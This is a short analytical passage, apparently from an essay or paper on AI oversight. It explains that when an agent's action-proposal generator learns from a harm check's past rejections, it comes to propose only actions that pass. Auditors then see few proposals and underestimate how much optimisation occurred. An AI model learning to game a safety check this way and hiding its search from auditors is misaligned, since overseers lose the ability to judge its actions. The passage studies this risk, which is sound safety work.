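An auditor would learn less if developers trained the part of the system that proposes actions. An agent can compare every possible action when choosing among three software changes but not during a long task, so it will need a generator that suggests promising ones. If training favours suggestions that achieved the user's goal, some of the preference moves into the generator's weights, as it did when Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on games it had won. If the generator also learns from the harm check's past decisions, the number of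 proposals in the code understates how much searching has taken place, because a generator that makes only ten proposals may have learned from thousands of earlier rejections which kinds get through.
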